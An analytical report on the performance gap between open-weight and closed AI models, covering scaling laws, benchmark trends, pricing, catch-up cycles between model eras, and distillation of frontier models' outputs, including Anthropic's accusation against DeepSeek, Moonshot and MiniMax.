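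- Multi-head latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read. They take up 70 kilobytes per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models need.
- The mixture-of-experts layers do much of their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.
- A redesigned network lets the chips exchange data more efficiently.
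- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict more than one token ahead, which also speeds up its answers.

V3 also gives a rough check on the yearly rates. It took about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 21 months later, and DeepSeek rated it close to the best closed models of the day, which were better than the original GPT-4. That implies a saving of at least 2.9 times a year, in line with the 2024 estimate. (Some of it may have come from training on other models' outputs.)

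The next generation shows how an open developer builds on other people's work. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new model keeps V3's mixture-of-experts framework and multi-token prediction, and adds Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) that other researchers introduced in 2024. It also adopts hyper-connections, a published method for widening the path that carries information between a model's layers. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many such layers, so it constrained how the signals mix to keep them from growing from one layer to the next. The paper gives the equations and settings, so a competitor could avoid repeating DeepSeek's failed attempts.

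When processing a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for its key-value cache. But DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro still trailed the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning. By the rule of thumb above, its pre-training took nearly $10^{25}$ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. DeepSeek had used its better methods and more compute to train a more capable model, but the leading closed models had also improved.

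### Savings that grow with scale

The main objection is that some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so they help the leader most even if everyone adopts them on the same day. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this by training small models with and without certain innovations. The changes they tested made training only about eight times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard language-model design before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study.

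They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 8-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated that, at 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to an early Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. These two innovations accounted for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that, as training runs grew, earlier researchers could have mistaken the rising benefit from one old innovation for a steady supply of new ones.

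An innovation of this kind raises $k$ instead of $b$ in the equation above, and $k$ doesn't cancel out. If $k$ rose from 0.168 to 0.2, the score gap from a tenfold compute disadvantage would grow from 0.39 to 0.46 points.

However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and reaching the 2023 frontier meant extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Both innovations are also old and public, and DeepSeek and OpenAI already benefit from them, so any advantage the innovations gave the leaders is part of today's gap. The gap would widen further in this way only if someone found new innovations that favour scale.

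*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and looked for methods to suit them. If so, a shortage of chips could push developers towards methods that suit smaller runs. DeepSeek's record fits that explanation.

### Who learns from whom

A second objection is that leaders copy followers. Advocates of a closing gap can reply that closed developers now keep their methods from one another, so several of them may pay to discover the same thing, while open-weight developers build on each other's published work. DeepSeek was still adding to that work in September with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes the model's architecture layer by layer.

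This reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers too. Published methods raise $b$ for every developer, and any method a company keeps secret raises only its own $b$. Secrecy at the frontier therefore favours the leaders unless their methods leak quickly or open-weight developers together invent more than any one closed developer.

The short lag might also have more to do with data than with methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that many innovations were valuable mainly because they made large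 runs possible. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that laggards catch up within months because they can copy data, but not training tricks, through a closed model's public interface. If so, their ability to keep up depends more on access to the leaders' models, which the leaders can restrict, than on the free spread of ideas.

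## The case for convergence: plateaus and models as commodities

Followers would also reach roughly the same level as the leaders if returns to scale flattened and the leaders' progress slowed. People who predict convergence often merge this technical claim with an economic one, that models will become good enough for most tasks, so buyers will choose by price even if the best models keep improving. Either claim could be true without the other. A company that only wants its invoices sorted may not care about further improvements. But if models stopped improving while they still made costly mistakes, buyers might pay a lot for small differences between them.

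*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a detailed version of the technical claim, that models are plateauing. The economic claim, that models are becoming commodities, is more common. A leaked Google memo made a version of it in 2023, and Tunguz, an investor, wrote in June 2026 that open models had "crossed the good enough threshold for most use cases". Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because a cheap alternative limits what closed developers can charge. The newsletter post *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity* combines the two claims.

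### Why a fixed compute advantage buys less and less

The technical claim rests on how a model's average prediction error, or loss, falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler form of the scaling law in the previous section, with coefficients from earlier research:

$$L(F) = 1.7 + 1070\,F^{-0.155},$$

where $F$ is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the part that training can't remove, and the second term is the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, since $2^{1/0.155} \approx 88$.

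If a leader always has ten times a follower's compute, its reducible loss is always 30% lower, because $10^{-0.155} \approx 0.70$. But reducible loss shrinks as both models use more compute, so the difference between their losses shrinks too.

| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | 2.116 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
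| $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| $10^{26}$ | $10^{27}$ | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Each time both sides multiply their compute by a hundred, the difference roughly halves.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which the follower spends $1,000 on every training run while the leader starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. With their figures, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending more than $300 million per run. (After twenty years it would be about 0.01, but the leader's run would cost over $100 trillion, so the later part of the curve is not a realistic forecast.)

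Their evidence from real models was mixed. The best models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models at any price, but the gap seemed to be steady or growing for models with a fixed number of parameters.

### Why small differences in loss can still matter

If the compute ratio between closed and open models stays constant, the gap between them also stays constant in ECI points, as the previous section showed, but it shrinks in loss. Whether the models converge therefore depends on which measure better reflects what users want.

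*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper by some of the same authors, works out when the gap closes if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, the leader's advantage eventually disappears. In chess, for instance, any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a bigger computer is no better for that purpose. On a measure with no upper limit, the advantage disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log \log F$, where $F$ is compute, given some conditions on the shape of the curve.

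The length of task a model can complete has no obvious upper limit. If a task has $n$ independent steps and the model fails each one with probability $\varepsilon$, the longest task it can finish with probability $q$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task a model can complete. If the error rate falls in proportion to reducible loss, a leader with ten times the compute makes 30% fewer errors per step.

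| | Follower now | Leader now | Follower later | Leader later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Success on a 50-step task | 61% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| Longest task at 50% success | 69 steps | 99 steps | 693 steps | 990 steps |

The leader's advantage on the 50-step task falls from ten percentage points to between one and two, but its advantage in task length grows from 30 steps to almost 300. By this scaling law, a tenfold fall in errors takes nearly three million times as much compute, or about six years of progress if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the step counts are only illustrative.

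A model can also gain an important ability with little change in its average loss. Few tokens in a large collection of text depend on arithmetic, for example, so learning arithmetic barely lowers a model's average loss. And in a contest, a small advantage may be enough to win most of the time.

Gundlach and colleagues limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and say they are unsure about reinforcement learning and synthetic data. This exception is large because post-training alone can now produce a new flagship model. The mathematics supports convergence on fixed tests and simple tasks, but provides much less evidence about long or open-ended work.

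### Scores that have bunched together

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts these votes into ratings like those in chess. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, reported that the best closed model's lead in these ratings over the best open-weight model fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

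The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), shows the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one falling from 15.2% in May 2023 to 0.5% in August 2024, then growing to 3.4% by March 2026. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Tunguz explains that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. By the same formula, the closed model would have won 73% of comparisons in May 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 57% in March 2026.

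The gap between the leading closed developers has also narrowed. Fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies in March 2026, compared with about 97 for the top four models a year earlier.

But Arena may no longer distinguish well between strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 led the table in March, and on 22 November it was still one point above Claude Fable 5.2, the newer model that led Raschka's December comparison. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of everyday chat, and most users may be unable to tell which of two excellent answers to an ordinary question is better. Stanford HAI adds that a high rating may partly reflect tuning to the platform. The ratings therefore support the economic claim, at least for chat, better than the technical one.

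Scores on other benchmarks have reached their ceilings. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. In several tests of professional work such as tax and legal reasoning, as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. When the leader has nearly mastered a test, a shrinking gap on it is weak evidence about abilities that the test doesn't measure. Some tests are also faulty. One review judged up to 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to be invalid.

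### Little sign of a plateau

Harder tests show rapid progress. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66%.

The best models were still improving at the end of 2026. By Raschka's figures, the highest score by a closed model on the Progress Index rose by more than 31 points in about three months to 3 December, more than twice the gap between the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo.

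The length of the tasks that models can complete has also grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, fitted trends to METR's data. The length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, which were about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, even without a plateau at the frontier. Neither rate looks like a plateau, but the difference between them needs confirmation, because Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

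### Prices in late 2026

The claim that models are becoming commodities doesn't depend on a plateau in capabilities, and prices give it more support. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about one-sixtieth as much in 2026 as 45 months earlier. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

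Two months later, closed models had become the better value at almost every budget. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) estimates each model's cost per task and picks the most capable model that fits each of 201 budgets, from 1% to three times the cost of GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best choice at 41% of those budgets in June and 3% by 31 October. Most of that drop was due to two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

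Part of the disagreement comes from what each company measured. Mozilla compared the best open-weight model with the most expensive closed ones, while Village also counted the closed developers' cheaper models. Village used its own index and the prices of hosted services, though open models can cost less on a buyer's own hardware. When Village widened the range of budgets, the open share rose to 16%, because tiny open models win at the lowest budgets.

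Open models have lost this kind of lead before. Their share reached 52% at the end of September 2025, after a DeepSeek release, and fell to 30% by the end of the year. Village suggests that closed developers can respond quickly by distilling their own best models into cheaper ones. For example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5.

This is roughly what Patience's argument implies. Competition from open models can push prices down even if closed developers make most of the sales, so commoditization wouldn't necessarily favour open-weight developers.

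### What buyers pay for

In 2025, buyers mostly did not treat models as commodities, because they did not pick the cheapest of several equally good ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Open models there cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) also found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at six times the price of open models. Closed models took nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan.

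Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. As prices fell, many buyers switched to stronger models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of the study quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

Use of open-weight models grew in 2026. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, according to Mozilla. Open-weight models also processed 56% of the tokens that month on a similar service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). But these services attract developers who want to switch between models, and OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's study. In large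 companies, open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in August (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

Lambert responds to the economic claim by arguing that some buyers will keep paying for the best model because their own output depends on it. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, an essay for Interconnects, Lambert calls coding agents the first large market where buyers do this, and would pay $2,000 a month for them. Even if extra intelligence stopped being useful, closed developers could compete on speed or efficiency, helped by designing the model, software and hardware together. Open models would meanwhile spread through many cheaper uses, where a company would find one good enough for a particular task and keep it for years. Lambert expects this second market to grow more slowly but eventually to be worth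 more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Anthropic's revenue supports the first part of the argument. It rose 45% in one quarter to $16.8 billion, Patience reports, although it had grown about 147% the quarter before.

Lambert (2026) also argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that closed developers are vulnerable because they have to keep reinventing the frontier. If coding ability saturates, they will need to find other valuable work in which their models are clearly better, or they will depend on customer relationships and inertia. There are already signs of saturation. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In figures that Mozilla collected, mostly from developers, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On professional knowledge work, however,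 Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which implies that it would win about 63% of comparisons. The premium for closed models may be moving from coding to that kind of work.

If models became commodities and buyers stopped paying extra for the best one, closed developers would struggle to finance ever larger training runs, and their compute advantage might stop growing. But low prices hurt open-weight developers too. In its first report, Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use and earned 4% of the revenue. DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Lambert thinks open developers may eventually stop chasing the frontier because they can't afford it, and build cheaper, specialised models instead. In that case, models could become commodities for most buyers while the capability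 gap between the best open and closed models widened.

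## The case for a lasting lag: repeated breakthrough and imitation

Other forecasters expect open-weight models to stay behind closed ones but remain competitive. A closed developer works out how to make models do something new, other developers copy it, and the gap narrows until the next advance widens it again. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote that by far the most likely outcome is that the best open models will keep trailing the best closed ones by six to nine months. Every four to six months, a strong open release prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller. Lambert considers these claims overblown because closed developers keep finding more valuable tasks for their models while others catch up on the old ones.

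In an essay two months later, Lambert estimated that the industry moves to a new set of benchmarks every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT, developers competed on chat, math and simple code. Through 2025 they turned to complex coding and simple agentic tasks, in which a model uses other software to carry out a job in many steps. The leading companies are now moving into specialised work such as accounting and law. Followers have to change their methods at each shift, so those that copied one advance may not manage to copy the next.

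Mozilla likewise wrote in September that the gap "resets every release cycle". Tunguz (2026) sees a similar pattern in Arena's ratings, where open and closed models scored about the same for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1's release, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 put closed models ahead.

### Timing the cycle

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has made the most detailed attempt to time the cycle. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at the firm divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They gave each era its own benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark distinguishes between the models of its time but stops being informative once models master it. They ran most of the tests themselves, scored models relative to the best result in each era, which they set to 100, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weights.

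The benchmarks for early scaling were school math problems (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), trivia (TriviaQA) and a multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro). In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9, which was 35.8 points behind the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. By December, DeepSeek-V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. OpenAI had made it easier to catch up by focusing on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter.

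OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, opened the next era in September 2024. The new benchmarks included the AIME math competition and Humanity's Last Exam. This time the gap started at only 12.1 points, thanks to DeepSeek-R1. An updated R1 closed it in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, with a score of 78.

The agentic benchmarks cover work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), banking tasks (τ³-banking) and software engineering (DeepSWE). Cloutier and colleagues start this era with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, because it was the first model to work reliably as an agent, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months with a score of 56.3, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months with 72.4.

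They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and call the trend "remarkably consistent". One objection is that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, which would make followers look faster than they are. They respond that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, while Anthropic's Mythos, even if it finished training in mid-February 2026, did so only 114 days before the release of Fable 5.

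### Does the catch-up time halve?

There are only two halvings across the three eras, and both depend on which models mark the start and finish. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, or by about 30%. The 8.5-month figure is also disputable. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks and timed how long open models took to cross each one after a closed model had. The original R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months. If 4.3 months replaces 8.5, the catch-up time fell sharply between the first two eras and has not fallen since.

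The opening gaps of 35.8 and 12.1 points are also hard to compare, because the two eras have different tests and top scores. Neither gap measures the closed developer's lead on the day of its breakthrough, because Llama 2 and R1 each came out about four months after the closed model that started the comparison.

Closed developers have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals shows how many releases the leaders typically made while the followers caught up. (The 17 months in the first row runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023.)

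| Closed model | Open model that caught up | Catch-up time | Catch-up time in frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.6 |

By this measure, followers have not narrowed the gap, though the measure understates their progress if each recent release was a smaller step than the earlier ones.

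Another halving would cut the catch-up time to between 2.4 and 3 months, about the minimum that Anson Ho allows for training a model with a new method. To catch up much faster, followers would have to start before the leader's model came out. This is possible when researchers can see an advance coming. By mid-2024, months before o1-preview, every major developer was publishing research on letting models use more computation to produce an answer.

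Measurements on a single scale don't show the lag halving either. Raschka's release-day figures show it growing between Llama 3.1 405B and R1, and the benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues used show it growing again since.

### How much depends on the benchmarks

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests, as Kimi K3 shows. K3 scored above Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, on the SemiAnalysis composite. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

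Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code. They also say that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work, especially public ones, because a developer can raise its score by building training tasks that closely resemble the test. Their agentic benchmarks are mostly new, which limits memorization but doesn't prevent this kind of preparation.

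Followers may therefore progress fastest on the best-known tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found in June that the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024 and would reach zero around 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. Across 18 separate measures from the same company, however, Dborin found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka measured an overall lag of three months on the company's Progress Index.

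The evidence supports a recurring catch-up of several months much better than it supports a catch-up time that keeps halving.

### A sawtooth instead of a steady trend

If the gap moves in cycles, a chart of the difference in scores should look like a sawtooth, jumping when a closed developer introduces a new paradigm, such as reasoning, and shrinking as others copy it. A steadily growing compute advantage would instead make the gap widen even between breakthroughs. If progress at the frontier plateaued, followers could close the gap, and no new jump would reopen it.

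Suppose each new paradigm adds $J$ points to the leader's score, a new one arrives every $T$ months, and followers need $C$ months to copy it, closing the extra gap at a steady rate. If the gap is otherwise $G_0$ and $C$ is no longer than $T$, the average gap over a cycle is

$$\bar{G} = G_0 + J\,\frac{C}{2T}.$$

About 14 months separated o1-preview from Claude Opus 4.5. With $T = 14$ and $C = 6$, the cycle adds about a fifth of the jump to the average gap. Halving $C$ would halve that addition, but only if new paradigms kept arriving at the same rate. If they also came twice as often, the average gap would stay the same.

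The time lag, by contrast, keeps growing gradually after a breakthrough until an open developer reproduces the advance, and then it drops. It doesn't jump on the day of the breakthrough because the date when closed models passed open models' current level stays the same.

The lag followed this pattern around the first reasoning models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the Intelligence Index to 324 open models and calculated the lag of each one that set a new open record. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, which only matched Claude 3 Opus when it came out in December 2024. R1 came out the next month, and the lag has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. But that version of the index uses tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which are much harder than those of the early-scaling era, and models from 2023 score so low on them that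 their order is unreliable. On the SemiAnalysis tests for early scaling, DeepSeek-V3 was almost level with GPT-4o. Depending on the tests, open models in December 2024 were either finishing one catch-up or far behind and about to begin the next.

Changing the tests can also make the measured gap jump without any new model. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its Intelligence Index because the best models had mastered it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a fifth version of the index, with harder tests and 60% of the weight on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from three points behind the leader on the previous version to 12 points behind on the new one, where it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kimi led on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but scored 37% on a revised Humanity's Last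 Exam, against 68% for Opus 5.5.

The sawtooth probably arises partly because testers replace tests whenever open models catch up on them. But testers replace a test because it no longer separates the best models, and by then it may hide a real lead. Lambert (2026) thinks the previous index made open models look better than they were. Lambert also expected the next major releases from Z.ai and Moonshot, then two to three months away, to make substantial gains on the new index. If the 12-point gap hardly changes after those releases, that will be evidence against the cycle.

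### Established benchmarks and everything else

Lambert's claim that open models won't keep up applies only to some areas. In an April 2026 Interconnects post on open-model bets, Lambert expects them to keep pace on well-established benchmarks. He expects closed models to keep their advantage where a user constantly brings new problems, such as when assisting a lawyer or an analyst.

Lambert most expects open models to stay close in coding, because GitHub holds a lot of public code and software can check automatically whether a program works. Dborin's figures fit this, with open models much further behind on some less familiar tests, such as WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. In specialised professional work, training data is more often private and good tests are harder to build. Lambert admits there is very limited evidence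 on how open and closed models compare there.

Given this distinction, a lasting lag is compatible with a widening gap. Open developers could catch up on each established benchmark within six months while closed developers build leads in a growing number of other fields. Lambert seems to hold both views, having predicted in February that the lag would persist and in April that American closed developers would clearly draw ahead.

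### What would break the cycle

Followers would catch up if no new paradigm arrived for long enough, much as they did in 2024 while OpenAI was making GPT-4 cheaper. An open-weight developer could also make the next breakthrough. Lambert's examples are a hundredfold cut in the cost of training and a way to merge and share expert models trained by different groups. Sharing experts would favour open developers because it works only if groups can get each other's weights. Lambert thinks such a discovery is most likely in China, where developers build openly on one another's work, but compares predicting it to science fiction.

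The gap would instead widen if new paradigms arrived faster than followers could copy them ($C > T$), because each jump would add to what remained of the last. The last two paradigms came 14 months apart, and the catch-up time is five or six months, so followers have had time to spare. They could lose that margin if advances came more often or became harder to copy. Lambert suggests that distillation already helps less than it did, because models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks than from a stronger model's answers.

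Closed developers could also delay imitation by withholding their best models. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this because of legal uncertainty, and projected that Chinese models would not match the overall capability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, until March 2027. That lag of about 11 months would be about twice K3's measured lag. For cyber security at least, the projection now looks too long, because in AISI's tests Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out seven months after Mythos Preview, matched the newer Claude Mythos 5.

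## Whether followers can keep learning from frontier models' outputs

Followers can buy a closed model's answers and train their own models on them, without knowing how the leader built it. This practice is called distillation. A developer can prevent it by withholding the model, but then loses the sales. American developers spent much of 2026 trying to stop distillation, so forecasts of the gap now depend partly on how much followers gain from it and whether the new defences work.

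### How distillation works

The follower writes many prompts covering the skills it wants its model to learn, such as fixing software or solving math problems. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers, with as much of the reasoning behind them as it can get. It then filters out wrong or repetitive answers, for instance by running the code or using another model to judge them. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest, training it further until it tends to produce similar answers.

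Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example from 2024, when researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 bilingual training examples. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

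Distillation originally meant only training the student on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains much more information than the single token the teacher chose. A company that distils its own model can still do this, or train the student on the teacher's internal activations (Frontier Model Forum, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), but outsiders usually get only text.

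A teacher model can also help with other parts of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes followers using American models to create practice tasks, clean training data, and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### What it saves, and what it transfers badly

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows their scores on competition math problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

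| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed on MATH by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold on GPQA Diamond. Part of the difference may come from the tests. R1's score on MATH was nearly perfect, so the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it could come within five points. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, the same model was 22 points behind. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a model as broadly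 capable as the teacher.

For broad capability, Ho has two rougher comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These comparisons concern data and model size, which don't convert neatly into compute. They are the main support for Ho's guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

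Distillation works best for skills that a teacher model can demonstrate in writing. It works less well for factual knowledge, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of it. Small student models also lose much of what the teacher can do, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, in which case their scores overstate how well they handle unfamiliar work.

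The teacher's exact reasoning is especially valuable. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8%, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar experiment with two students built on the same base model, and the one trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cyber security benchmarks. Both companies were arguing for hiding reasoning, but the results are plausible because a summary leaves out many of the steps a student could imitate. Even so, the student trained on summaries of Claude's reasoning solved more than 70% of the problems.

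### How much Chinese models owe to it

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. It said the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

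Lambert estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column below divides that estimate among the three companies in proportion to their number of exchanges, assuming that exchanges were equally long at all three.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, vision | 30–80 billion |
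| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 120–310 billion |

CNAS points out that even a third of the total would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, so its share was probably smaller than that dataset. The evidence against MiniMax is much stronger. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. (These figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and only Claude.)

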